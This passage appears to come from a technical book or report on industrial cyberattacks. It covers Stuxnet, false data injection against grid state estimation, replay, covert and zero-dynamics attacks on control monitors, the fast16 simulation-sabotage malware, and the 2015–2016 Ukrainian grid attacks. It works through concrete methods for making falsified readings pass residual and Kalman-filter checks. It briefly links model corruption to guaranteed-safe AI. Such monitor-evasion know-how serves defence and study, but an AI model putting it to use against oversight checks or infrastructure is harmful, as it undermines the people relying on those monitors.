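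Stuxnet had a modest effect on the enrichment programme. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported an update by the same think tank, which found that the attack had slowed the programme but had not stopped the accumulation of enriched uranium. Enrichment at Natanz halted for a time in November 2010. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, asked whether Stuxnet was responsible, but Iran gave no reason for the halt. A year later, Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, found that production had risen to about 150 kilograms a month, though Iran needed disproportionately more centrifuges to achieve it. The loss of centrifuges may have mattered more than its size suggests, because the think tank's estimate, quoted by the Iran Times, was that Iran had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 machines,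 of which it had already installed 9,000 and broken another 1,000 in routine use.

Langner argues that the attackers never wanted to destroy the centrifuges en masse. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had 5,000 more in reserve, so wrecking every working machine would have delayed it by no more than the two years he attributes to Stuxnet. Steady, unexplained failures would do as much harm and would also persuade Iran's engineers that they could not run their own plant. The pressure limit of 2007 and the month-long pauses in both versions are consistent with this theory.

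The theory fits the 2009 version less well, because spinning rotors at the breaking speed of aluminium is not a gentle attack. The change of method also counts against it. McDonald and colleagues take the switch from valves to rotor speed as a sign that the first attack had not fully achieved its aim, and the Institute for Science and International Security thinks the operators wanted to break more machines. Another weakness is that almost any damage short of total would count as a success under the theory. The attackers probably wanted limited, deniable damage in 2007 and were willing to risk much more by 2009.

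### Air-gapped networks since Stuxnet

Stuxnet was an unusually expensive attack, but it got in by an ordinary route. In 2021 the Slovak security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of espionage tools that attackers had built for air-gapped networks over fifteen years, four of which had emerged in the previous year. All 17 used USB drives and targeted Windows, SecurityWeek reported. The review covers only tools that investigators caught, so it could be missing methods that leave fewer traces than a USB stick. Still, it suggests that attackers have seldom needed more exotic methods, and that an isolated network of specialised equipment is exposed wherever an ordinary Windows computer connects to it.

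The newest of these cases involves a group that ESET calls GoldenJackal. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports ESET's finding that the group stole information from air-gapped government systems in Europe at least three times, again with USB drives. Espionage is harder than sabotage here because the stolen files have to cross the gap again on the way out, while Stuxnet's sabotage code had to cross it only once.

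## Falsified measurements and corrupted models: what a monitor cannot detect

At Natanz the screens and alarms displayed whatever the controller supplied, so a 21-second recording was enough to hide the valve attack. One defence is to check readings against one another and against the physics of the process. If the meter at one end of a pipe reports more water than the meter at the other end, either the pipe leaks or a meter is wrong. Power engineers have published methods for such checks since at least 1970, and they catch faulty meters well. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that these checks can miss a deliberate falsification of any size if the attacker knows the model behind them.

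### How a control centre checks its meters

A transmission grid is a network of buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. Meters measure the power flowing along the lines and entering or leaving at the buses. The control centre uses these readings to estimate the state of the grid, a smaller set of numbers from which all the flows can be calculated. In the DC power flow model, a common linear approximation, these numbers are voltage angles, roughly one per bus, which describe how far the alternating voltage at one bus runs ahead of the voltage at another. Operators use the estimated state to predict what would happen if a generator or a line failed, and they adjust the generators in advance.

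Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in a journal article with the same title, set out the standard method. Let z be the list of m meter readings, x the list of n state variables, and e the meters' errors. Then

z = Hx + e,

where H is a matrix with m rows and n columns. The layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines determine H. There are usually more meters than state variables, and every meter is slightly wrong, so no state fits all the readings exactly. The control centre takes the state that fits best:

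x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz.

This is the weighted least-squares estimate. The matrix W weights each meter by the inverse of its error variance, so more accurate meters count for more. The model predicts the readings Hx̂ for this state, and the difference r = z − Hx̂ is the residual. The software reports bad data if the residual's length ‖r‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold τ. Ordinary meter noise sometimes produces a large residual too, so engineers set τ according to how many false alarms they can tolerate.

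A grid with two state variables and three equally accurate meters illustrates the method. The meters read x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If the true state is x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.4, perfect meters read 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6. The third reading is redundant because it equals the first minus the second, and the check depends on this redundancy.

If the first meter drifts and reads 1.2, the first two readings differ by 0.8, but the third meter reads 0.6. Least squares spreads this discrepancy evenly across the three meters. It estimates x₁ as 1.133 and x₂ as 0.467, which would give readings of 1.133, 0.467 and 0.667. Each actual reading differs from these values by 0.067, so the residual has a length of √3 × 0.067, or about 0.115. In general, errors of a₁, a₂ and a₃ on these meters leave a residual of length |a₁ − a₂ − a₃|/√3.

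If each meter's normal errors have a standard deviation of 0.04, a threshold of 0.103 gives one false alarm in a hundred checks, and the drifting meter sets off the alarm. The operator still cannot tell which meter has drifted, because all three readings miss by the same amount.

### False data that fit the model

Now suppose an attacker adds 0.2 to the first and third meter readings. The three readings become 1.2, 0.4 and 0.8, which agree with each other. The control centre estimates x₁ as 1.2, and the residual is zero.

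The same trick works on a grid of any size. The attacker picks the error c that he wants in the estimated state and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

exactly what it was before. If the honest readings passed the test, the false ones pass as well, whatever the threshold. The attacker has described a different state of the grid, one that could perfectly well have occurred, and the model has no grounds for rejecting it. Failing meters would produce such an error only if several of them happened to drift by matching amounts at the same time.

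Securing two of the three meters restores detection. Every error that leaves no residual has the form (c₁, c₂, c₁ − c₂). If nobody can alter the first two readings, c₁ and c₂ must be zero, so the third entry must be zero too. An attacker who adds 0.2 to the third reading alone leaves a residual of 0.115, as the drifting meter did. Securing any two meters would work, but if only the first is secured, the attacker can add 0.2 to the second reading and subtract 0.2 from the third without leaving a residual.

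In general, the secured meters alone must be enough to determine the whole state, so the owner needs at least as many of them as there are state variables. On a grid with 300 buses, that means about 300 meters. Even then, an attacker can exploit the threshold's tolerance for noise, in what Liu and colleagues call a generalised attack. In the small example, adding 0.17 to a single meter's reading leaves a residual of 0.098, just under the limit.

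Liu and colleagues tested the attack on a standard research model of a 300-bus grid with 1,122 meters. The attacker had to alter only 10 meters in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen state variable. If any error would do, an ordinary PC took about 110 milliseconds to find an attack that altered no more than four meters. So few meters are needed because each bus connects to only a few others, and a false angle at one bus affects only the meters around it.

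Getting the knowledge and access needed for the attack is harder. The attacker must know H, which changes whenever a line fails or goes out for maintenance. Normally only the power company's control centre has the current version. The attacker must also alter the readings, either at the meters, many of which are inside guarded substations, or on the computers that collect them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge these obstacles and add that experienced operators might notice something odd and that the linear model becomes inaccurate on large grids.

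A false estimate also does harm only when someone acts on it. In *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) therefore studied how such errors could affect power lines. They simulated a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 buses, along with two routines that control rooms commonly run. One predicts the effects of possible equipment failures, and the other sets the generators' output at the lowest cost that keeps the grid secure. False data could cause these routines to set outputs that would overload a line if another component failed.

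A year later the same group was more sceptical. In *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks to Cause Physical Consequences*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that earlier attacks had relied on too simple a model of the control room's response. These attacks fail on a grid that meets the N-1 standard, which means it can lose any one component without overloading the rest. To do physical damage, the attacker would have to control a large share of the measurements and also physically cause a failure. The paper concludes that only an extremely sophisticated attacker could conceivably do this.

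How hard the first requirement is to meet depends on where the attacker is. Someone who has to tamper with meters one substation at a time will be unable to reach a large share of them, whereas someone inside the control centre could alter all the readings in one place. But an intruder in the control centre may also be able to operate the breakers directly, and would then need false data mainly to hide the attack, which is how Stuxnet's makers used it. The second requirement follows from the first study, in which the overload appeared only after a failure.

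### Replayed readings and the secret signal

Readings also have to make sense from one moment to the next. A Kalman filter, the standard tool for tracking a changing process, uses the latest estimate and the latest commands to predict the next reading. In the usual notation the process follows

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ, yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ,

where x is the state at step k, u the command, y the readings, and w and v random noise. The monitor adds up the squared prediction errors, scaled by their normal size, over the last several steps and raises an alarm if the total is too high.

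An attacker can get past this monitor without any model of the plant. He records the sensors during normal operation, then plays the recording back to the control room while he disturbs the process. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares this to intruders who replay old footage to a security camera's monitor. When a plant is running steadily, earlier readings have the same statistics as current ones, so the recording itself looks normal.

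The filter's first predictions will not quite match the recording, because the two start from different moments. According to Liu, Mo and Johansson's survey *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, whether the mismatch lasts depends on the matrix F = (A + BL)(I − KC), where L is the gain with which the controller reacts to the estimate and K the gain with which the filter corrects itself. If F is stable, repeated multiplication by F shrinks the mismatch to nothing, and the monitor soon raises alarms no more often than it would by chance. If F is unstable, the mismatch grows and the monitor almost certainly catches the replay.

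For plants of the first kind, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a remedy in 2009, now called physical watermarking. The controller adds a small random signal to each command and keeps a record of it. A monitor can then recognize replayed measurements because they contain the response to an old signal instead of the current one.

The signal costs something even when nobody attacks, because it makes the controller give slightly wrong commands. Suppose that it has zero mean and covariance Q, and that engineers measure performance by a cost J, which adds the squared deviations of the process to the squared control effort, each with a weight. The random signal uses extra effort, which costs VQ if V is the weight on effort. It also pushes the process about, adding BQBᵀ to the variance of the state at each step. If S is the total future cost of a unit of such disturbance, the increase is

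ΔJ = tr[(V + BᵀSB)Q],

where tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. The gain in detection also comes from a short calculation. During a replay the prediction contains today's signal and the recording contains an old, independent one. Their difference has twice the variance of either, and some of it carries over from each step to the next through F. The average of the monitor's test statistic therefore rises by 2 tr(CᵀP⁻¹CU), where P is the normal covariance of the prediction errors and U solves U = BQBᵀ + FUFᵀ.

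The simplest plant has one state variable, one sensor and A = B = C = 1. If both kinds of noise have a variance of 1 and the controller's penalty weights deviation and effort equally, F is about 0.15, so an ordinary monitor would miss a replay. Without a secret signal, the penalty is 2.24. A signal with a variance of 0.1 adds 0.26 to it, or 12 per cent, and raises the average test statistic during a replay from 1 to 1.08. The statistic is so noisy that the monitor must average about 1,300 readings before this change is twice as large as the normal scatter. A signal with a variance of 0.4 cuts this to about 80 readings but raises the penalty by 47 per cent.

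The engineer therefore has to decide how much performance to give up for a quicker alarm, a choice that *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (2014) treats as an optimisation problem. Later work has improved this trade-off. According to Liu, Mo and Johansson, the best possible test uses the monitor's record of the secret signal to look for that signal's particular trace. Other designs send the signal only at intervals, or mark the sensor readings and remove the mark at the receiving end, which leaves control unaffected. None of this would have been easy to apply at Natanz, because the valves that Stuxnet hijacked were either open or shut and could not make small random corrections.

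### Attackers with a model of the plant

The secret signal fails to expose an attacker who can calculate how his interference changes the readings. In a covert attack, he adds his own commands to the controller's and simulates their effect in parallel with the real plant. If the simulated effect on the state is xᵃ, he subtracts Cxᵃ from the readings before they reach the control room. The control room then receives exactly what the sensors would have reported without him, including the response to the secret signal. A thief could do the same to a water tank by draining it and raising the gauge's reading by the drop in level.

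*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) sets out the limits of detection for any plant that linear equations describe. It defines an attack as undetectable if the plant could have produced the same readings without an attack, from some possible starting state. No monitor that uses only the readings and the model could then distinguish the attack from normal operation.

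A monitor that checks each set of readings by itself, as the grid's residual test does, cannot detect an attack that acts only on the process, because uncorrupted sensors give consistent readings even if the plant is heading for disaster. A monitor that also uses the equations of motion is much harder to evade, because false readings must fit those equations at every instant. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that an attack can still evade such a monitor if, and only if, it excites the plant's zero dynamics, which are movements inside the plant that cancel out at every sensor.

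A plant with two quantities, of which only the first has a sensor, can illustrate this. At each step,

x₁ becomes 0.5x₁ + x₂ + u, and x₂ becomes 0.9x₂ − 0.3u.

Left alone, both quantities settle to zero. An attacker who can reach only the commands, not the sensors, sends u = −0.01 and increases its magnitude by 20 per cent at every step. The command and the hidden quantity x₂ soon push the first quantity in opposite directions by almost equal amounts. The first quantity's reading never moves by more than about 0.015, which ordinary noise would conceal, and it drifts back towards zero. After 50 steps, x₂ has reached about 91. A real valve or motor would hit its limits well before step 50, but the damage might come first. A second sensor, on x₂, would reveal the attack within a few steps of it becoming serious.

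The same paper proves that a secret test signal does not change which attacks are undetectable. In a linear plant, the readings are the sum of the response to the attack and the response to everything else. If the response to the attack is invisible, adding a random signal to the rest leaves it invisible, even if the attacker does not know the signal. A test signal can expose a replay attack only because replay is not the best attack available. An attack that escapes detection in a noiseless plant also escapes it in a noisy one, and noise can hide some attacks that would otherwise be detected. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, in *Security in Stochastic Control Systems*, propose a measure of how hard an attack on a noisy plant is to detect.

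Identifying which signals an attacker has corrupted takes more redundancy than detecting that something is wrong. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that k corrupted signals can be impossible to identify whenever some group of up to 2k corrupted signals could escape detection. If an attacker would need to corrupt at least five signals to stay hidden, the monitor can therefore identify the corrupted signals only when there are one or two.

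These limits are for the worst case, because the theorems assume an attacker who knows the plant's equations exactly, knows its full state at every moment and has unlimited computing power. *Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems* compares attackers more practically, by what they know about the system, what they can read and what they can alter. The attacks in this section differ in all three respects. The paper also demonstrates several attacks on a laboratory process of four water tanks.

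| Attack | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must control | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False data injection | The current layout of the grid and the properties of its lines | A matching group of meters | Enough secured meters to determine the state |
| Replay | No model, but a recording of normal readings | The sensors, and some way to disturb the process | A secret signal in the commands |
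| Covert attack | An accurate model of how the process moves | The commands and every sensor they affect | A sensor beyond the attacker's reach, or errors in his model |
| Zero-dynamics attack | An accurate model of how the process moves | The commands | A sensor on the hidden quantity |

Replay requires the least knowledge and is the only one of the four attacks that investigators have found in a real sabotage program, Stuxnet. The two attacks in the lower rows require a model accurate enough that its errors can't be distinguished from noise. The predictability that helped Stuxnet's makers model Natanz also lets an owner set a tight alarm threshold, which leaves the attacker little room for error. A few sensors that report over a separate path help the owner more, because even a perfect model would not give the attacker control of them.

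### fast16, malware that altered the calculations

All these checks assume that the defender's own model is correct. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026), a report by the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, shows that attackers had found a way to corrupt the calculations themselves about two decades earlier. It describes malware that changed the results of engineering simulations. The malware's two main files carry build dates of July and August 2005. Such dates are easy to fake, but these are consistent with the code, which was made for Windows 2000 and XP.

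The name fast16 had been public since 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed drivers that NSA operators might find on a target's computer, with instructions for each. The note beside fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". Someone uploaded a copy of the malware to a public scanning service in October 2017, and almost no antivirus program has flagged it since. According to Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found the copy in 2019 but could not work out its purpose for years, until he and Vitaly Kamluk turned to AI for help.

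fast16 left the simulation program's file on disk unchanged. It installed a driver, a component deep inside Windows, which altered the program's instructions as the computer read them into memory. The driver looked only at programs built with Intel's compiler, and it searched them for 101 patterns. Most of its alterations simply redirected the program, but one inserted a block of arithmetic that scaled the numbers in three of the program's tables.

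An engineer who doubted a result could have repeated the calculation on another computer. The malware was designed to defeat this check. It copied itself to other machines on the same network through shared folders with weak or default passwords, so a second machine would have produced the same wrong answer. It also did not install itself on computers that ran any of 18 security products.

SentinelLABS could not identify all the programs that fast16 was meant to alter. It compared the patterns with a large collection of software from the period and named three candidates: LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, a structural design program; and MOHID, which models water. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis published within days, examined the inserted calculations. Once some quantity in the simulation reached five times a reference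 value, the code replaced part of the results with an artificial curve that stayed fixed whatever the simulation did next. The curve left low values unchanged, turned high ones into a constant, and joined the two with a straight line.

Reversemode could not tell what the quantities were. He considered LS-DYNA a likely target, without solid evidence, and guessed that the code made a material look stronger than it was. His analysis lists some of the code's constants, including 19, 48 and 60, in case a reader recognised them.

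Symantec's *Fast16*, which followed in May 2026, supplied most of the answer. It confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and a similar program called AUTODYN. Two of the malware's three methods of tampering acted only if the user had chosen a mathematical model for high explosives and the simulated material's density had passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Symantec concludes that the material was uranium, which reaches such a density only when the explosives of a nuclear weapon compress it. This also fits the unexplained constants. Uranium's normal density is about 19, and the malware used 48 and 60 among the densities that set the slope of its line.

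The programs and the interest in explosives are therefore facts that anyone can check in the code. Uranium is a strong inference, and Iran as the target is a weaker one. David Albright, whose institute estimated Stuxnet's damage, bases the inference about Iran on the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium. He told Zetter Zero Day that he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. The main evidence of authorship is the NSA's list, which suggests the United States or an ally. Nobody has identified an infected organisation, so nobody can say how well isolated the target was, although the same article describes it as air-gapped.

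The effect on the engineers is the least certain part. In one of the methods, the reported pressure falls linearly as a share of the true value, from 100 per cent at a density of 30 to 1 per cent at 60. At a density of 33 it would be about 10 per cent too low. Albright thinks the engineers would have concluded that their design did not compress the uranium enough, and would have wasted time and resources trying to fix it. In Symantec's own test, the tampering made the simulated material compress more than it should have, and Symantec leaves open whether users saw false failures, false successes or nonsense. SentinelLABS raised the possibility that corrupted results could contribute to catastrophic damage in real equipment. Albright doubts that the engineers ever reached that point, because they would have noticed that something was wrong.

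The engineers may well have suspected the simulation software without suspecting sabotage. The malware's 101 patterns fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different version of the simulation programs. If the attackers added the groups in the order in which they appear, they added support for one older version after support for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users had gone back to the older version when their results looked odd, and that the attackers then adapted the malware to it.

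SentinelLABS says fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years, counting to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. But Stuxnet's valve attack was in circulation by 2007, and Zetter's *Zero Day* reports that its makers registered the internet addresses for its control servers in November 2005. The two programs were probably in development at the same time.

A second computer on the same network was of very little use as a check on the first, because fast16 could spread to both. Reliability engineers would call this a shared cause of failure, and adding a third machine to the network would not have helped. But fast16 spread only to nearby machines on the internal network and altered only the programs it was designed to target, so repeating the calculation on an unconnected computer, or with unrelated software, could have exposed it. The same precaution applies wherever safety depends on a computed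 model, including the world models in proposals for guaranteed-safe AI.

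## The Ukrainian grid attacks of 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity in three regions of Ukraine. They logged in from outside with staff passwords and opened circuit breakers through the power companies' own control software. About 225,000 customers lost power in the first publicly acknowledged blackout caused by a cyberattack. The attackers had an easier task than Stuxnet's makers, who had to send a program across an air gap and could not steer it afterwards. On 17 December 2016, malware called Industroyer (also CrashOverride) automatically opened the breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv.

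Neither network had an air gap. Both were firewalled networks with remote access, the third step on the scale of isolation. *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the 2015 networks a router separated the offices from the control systems, but the firewall rules were wrong. Staff could also enter the control network through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that lets a distant computer work as if it were on site. The VPN required only a user name and password. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), prepared for E-ISAC, the body through which North American power companies share security information, reports that the firewall also let someone outside use the remote-control tools on the companies' computers.

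The lines between control rooms and substations were probably better protected. Salazar, Castro and colleagues explain in *A Tale of Two Industroyers* that grid companies generally lease private lines, which in principle nobody can reach from the public internet. The attackers took over computers at the control-room end, and the lines carried their commands like any others, so they did not need to break into the lines themselves.

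### From the first emails to the control room

The 2015 attack targeted three regional distribution companies, which deliver power to homes and businesses. One served the region around Kyiv, and the others served Prykarpattia and Chernivtsi in western Ukraine.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) traces the preparation back to 12 May 2014, when the Prykarpattia company received an email that was part of a campaign aimed at Ukraine's railway administration. The attachment, a program disguised as a Word document, infected a computer even though 16 of 52 antivirus products recognised it. It is uncertain whether this infection led to the blackout nineteen months later. Whitehead and colleagues begin their account in March 2015, with emails that appeared to come from the Ukrainian energy ministry.

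The March emails carried a Word or Excel file that displayed a prompt to enable macros, small programs embedded in a document. Readers who clicked to enable them installed BlackEnergy 3, malware that gave the attackers access to the computer. This step did not require a software flaw. In April the attackers installed another backdoor, and they then explored the office networks for months.

To get staff passwords, the attackers broke into the server that held the staff accounts at the Prykarpattia company. At the Kyiv company, they intercepted passwords by a method that investigators never identified. They could then log in through the VPN as employees and had little further need for malware. In the US government's account, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, investigators suspect that BlackEnergy supplied the first passwords but are not certain, and they say any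 similar tool would have worked as well.

Each company used different software to run its grid, so the attackers had to learn three systems. By December they had compromised operators' computers in at least 17 local dispatch centres. They had also written corrupted software for a type of communication device in the substations. E-ISAC's analysts are highly confident that the attackers tested their tools before using them.

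Idaho National Laboratory counts 48 traces that such preparation would leave, and considers 34 of them fairly easy to notice. Its analysts, unlike the companies' staff, knew what they were looking for. The long preparation gave the defenders many chances to notice the intruders, but only if someone was assigned to look, and press reports suggest that nobody was continuously monitoring the control networks for intruders.

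### The afternoon of 23 December

At about 3:30 p.m. operators in Chernivtsi saw their cursors move by themselves and open breakers. The attack on the Kyiv company began within a minute or so. There the attackers used their own copy of the control software to send commands straight to the company's grid management system. Half an hour later the cursors began to move in Prykarpattia. The attackers had locked out the operators, who could only watch and, in some cases, film the screen.

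At 4:10 p.m., staff at one company disabled the administrator account that the attackers were using. The attackers switched to a second administrator account. The staff then shut down the whole SCADA system, and finally the VPN. Another attempt to cut off remote access was in time to save only one substation. The attack lasted about an hour. Whitehead and colleagues conclude that several people carried it out together, because breakers opened within minutes of one another across many dispatch centres and the cursors moved as if people were controlling them.

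The companies reported that 225,000 customers lost power, and all the main accounts repeat this figure. The number of substations is less certain. E-ISAC's analysts give at least 27 and say the true number is probably higher, which it must be, because the Kyiv company alone reported 30 that were off for three hours. Whitehead and colleagues and Idaho National Laboratory both give more than 50, but this is also the number of substations that the compromised dispatch centres could control, so it may include some that stayed on. The companies lost about 130 megawatts of demand, and the longest outages lasted six hours. E-ISAC's analysts rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low but acknowledge that the companies would probably call it critical.

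The evidence for this account is good but incomplete. CISA's account is based on an American team's interviews with staff at six organisations, three of which the attackers had entered without disrupting anything. The team could not examine the technical evidence itself. E-ISAC's analysts saw some of that evidence and consider the attack confirmed, although they had no recordings of network traffic and no logs from substation devices. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia almost at once, and the US government formally did so in 2021.

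### Harm through valid commands

Operators routinely open breakers to isolate lines for maintenance, and the equipment must respond to these commands for the work to be safe. On 23 December 2015, the attackers' commands had the right format and arrived over the usual communications link, so the substation equipment could not distinguish them from an operator's.

E-ISAC's analysts reject early reports that blamed the blackout on BlackEnergy and on KillDisk, a program that the attackers used to wipe computers, because neither program could open a breaker. If the companies had removed all the malware that morning, the attackers could probably still have logged in with the stolen passwords and cut the power. The companies had in effect assumed that anyone at the controls of the SCADA system was an operator, and scanning for malware does not test that assumption.

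The attack also disconnected dozens of substations within an hour, which accidents seldom do. The N-1 standard covers the loss of only one component, but an attacker who takes over a control room can switch off every component it controls.

Salazar and colleagues simulated this danger on a model of a North American grid with more than 5,000 buses. They assumed that an attacker had captured one transmission company's control room and could disconnect all the company's equipment. The wider grid would probably survive if the company controlled about 100 devices or fewer, but would most likely collapse if it controlled more than 200. These numbers apply to one model grid, and the outcome also depends on whether the lost generation and lost demand balance. The results still give engineers a reason to limit how much equipment any single control room can operate, regardless of its firewall.

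### The attacks on recovery

An operator who sees that a breaker has opened by mistake can normally close it from the same screen within seconds, but the attackers had prepared for this in several ways.

Many substations contained serial-to-Ethernet converters, which translate network messages from the control centre into the simpler signals that substation equipment uses. While the breakers were opening, the attackers loaded corrupted firmware (a device's built-in software) into these converters. The converters stopped working, and their manufacturer could not repair them. Operators could no longer send commands to close the breakers, even from an uninfected computer.

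The order of these steps mattered. SecurityWeek explains that most industrial devices stay in their last state when they lose contact with the control centre. This is probably why the Polish attacks of December 2025 disabled such devices without causing a blackout. In Ukraine, the attackers opened the breakers before cutting the connection, so the devices' last state left the power off.

At the end of the attack, KillDisk erased files on operators' computers and servers and damaged the part of the disk a computer needs to start. In at least one case it also overwrote the display module of a remote terminal unit (RTU), the substation computer that reports measurements and passes commands to the breakers. According to Idaho National Laboratory, it hit computers in the finance and personnel departments too.

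The companies had backup power supplies to keep their equipment running during an outage. The attackers reached the supplies over the network and used the supplies' normal management functions to schedule a shutdown. This affected the servers at the Kyiv company and the telephone exchange in Prykarpattia. The supplies' probability of failure on demand did not measure this risk, because the attackers chose when the blackout and the backup failure would occur.

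Automated calls from foreign numbers also flooded the telephone lines. The Kyiv company first recorded this as a technical fault in its call centre, much as the engineers at Maroochy Shire had blamed faulty installation. The call centre was out of action for three hours. The company later said that the outage slowed its response, because without its SCADA screens it relied on customers to report where the power was off. E-ISAC's analysts first thought the calls were meant to slow the response, but later decided that the attackers more likely wanted to frustrate customers.

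After these events, CISA advised owners to plan how to operate or shut down safely if the control system is actively working against them. Most contingency plans assume only that the control system has stopped. Anderson and Needham's "Programming Satan's Computer" had given similar advice to designers of cryptographic protocols twenty years earlier.

### Restoring power by hand

The companies gave up on remote control and sent crews to the substations, where they closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within six hours.

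Manual operation worked because the attackers had changed the positions of the breakers without damaging them, and the lines and transformers were also intact. A crew can operate a breaker on site without the control centre, the converter or the network between them. Shutting down the SCADA system had also left the attackers unable to open the breakers again. The companies still had people who knew how to run the grid by hand, which a more heavily automated utility might not. E-ISAC's analysts think the three companies attracted the attackers because so many of their breakers could be opened remotely.

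The attack lasted one hour and caused a six-hour outage. More than two months later, the companies still could not operate the affected breakers remotely and had to rely on manual operation, which was slow and expensive.

Whether manual operation works as a fallback also depends on the process. A distribution line can go without power for six hours and suffer no damage, while an operator who loses control of a chemical reactor may have only minutes to respond. Closing a breaker by hand restores power only if the equipment behind it still works, so an attacker who wanted a longer blackout would have to damage something that crews could not quickly replace.

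### Industroyer at the Kyiv substation

The 2016 attack targeted Ukrenergo, which operates Ukraine's high-voltage transmission grid. Joe Slowik of Dragos, a US industrial security company, reconstructed the intrusion from logs and recovered files. According to *Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018), it may have begun as early as January 2016, weeks after the first blackout, again with phishing emails. The attackers were in the office network by October at the latest.

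On 1 December the attackers reached a computer connected to both the control network and the office network. They created two new accounts there and switched off the event log within about a minute, so they must have used a script. On 12 December they moved to database servers that collect measurements and therefore connect to much of the control network. From there they tried one administrator's password on more than 100 named machines. They spent the next few days checking their access and copied the malware to its targets on 16 and 17 December.

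Almost all of this relied on stolen passwords and ordinary administrative tools. The attackers had also installed their own backdoor, but Slowik found no sign that they used or needed it to deliver the malware. Only the final program was new, and he writes that even a junior security tester would recognise the methods.

*Win32/Industroyer* (Cherepanov, 2017), published by ESET, was the first full description of Industroyer. The program had a launcher, a wiper, and a component for each of four communication protocols (agreed formats for messages between machines) used in the power industry. IEC 101 and IEC 104 carry messages between a control room and its substations, IEC 101 over serial lines and IEC 104 over computer networks. IEC 61850 connects devices inside a substation. OPC lets control software from different manufacturers exchange data.

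The launcher waited for a preset time, then started one of the components. Most of these first stopped the legitimate control program or blocked its connection, so it could not reverse what followed. They then sent commands to the RTUs or other substation devices to open their breakers, and some kept repeating the command so operators could not close the breakers again. Two hours after the start, the launcher ran the wiper, which deleted files that describe how a substation's devices are configured and left the computer unable to restart.

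The malware sent valid commands to the RTUs, as Check Point Research notes, so the attackers did not need to exploit a flaw in the substation equipment to open the breakers. They needed to know the grid's protocols and the devices' addresses, which they could learn from inside the network.

Salazar and colleagues later ran the malware against a simulated grid and several real devices, and found that its communication was rather crude. The IEC 104 component skipped the usual opening exchange and ignored every reply, including error messages. The IEC 61850 component moved the breaker on an ABB device only when the device was in test mode, and had no physical effect on the Siemens devices tested. The researchers inferred that the attackers had tested the malware only on equipment they knew the victim used. Although each command was valid, a monitor that checked the whole exchange against the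 protocol's rules could have raised an alarm.

*New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* (Greenberg, 2019) reports that the malware opened every breaker at a transmission station north of Kyiv shortly before midnight. About a fifth of the capital lost power, and power returned after just over an hour, before the wiper was due to run. Investigators do not have the configuration files, so they cannot say which commands went to which breaker.

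### The attempt to disable protection relays

The malware used in the 2016 attack could communicate over four grid protocols, but it caused an outage of only an hour. In 2017 Dragos suggested that the attack might have been more of a proof of concept, because the attackers seemed to have left some of the malware's functions unused.

Slowik proposed a more alarming explanation in 2019, summarised in SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*. It starts from an extra tool that investigators had found with the malware. The tool exploited a known flaw in Siemens protection relays to make them stop responding. A simple blackout didn't require this tool, since the malware could open the breakers without touching the relays.

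Slowik thinks the attackers intended the damage to happen when operators restored power. The attackers would first open the breakers and wipe the computers. The operators would then hurry to restore supply manually, as they had in 2015. With the relays disabled, nothing would cut off an excessive current when the operators reconnected the lines, and it could damage transmission equipment. Repairs might take months.

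In this scenario the attacker disables the relay and then causes the operators to create the conditions it protects against, whereas in an Aurora attack the attacker closes the breaker himself.

The relay attack failed because of errors in the tool's code, so the relays kept working. The attackers had also tried to disrupt hundreds of control devices but compromised far fewer.

The tool's existence, target and failure are well established, but the intention behind it is an inference. The inference is reasonable, because a tool against relays would add little if the aim were only a blackout. In 2017, ESET's announcement had already named equipment damage as a possible effect of the malware. Salazar and colleagues report that one component switched a breaker back and forth 36 times in quick succession, which may also have been an attempt to break something, though this evidence is weaker.

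The attackers may instead have wanted only to delay repairs, since crews would have had to find and restart the unresponsive relays. Disabling a relay does no damage unless excessive current follows, and Slowik accepts that other safeguards in the transmission system might have prevented harm.

The relay tool may also have been timed to run too late. According to Dragos's summary of Slowik's paper, disabling the protection was to be the final phase of the attack. But the wiper was not due to run until two hours after the start, and the operators restored power in just over an hour. If the relay tool was to run after the wiper, power would already have been back on, even if the code had worked perfectly.

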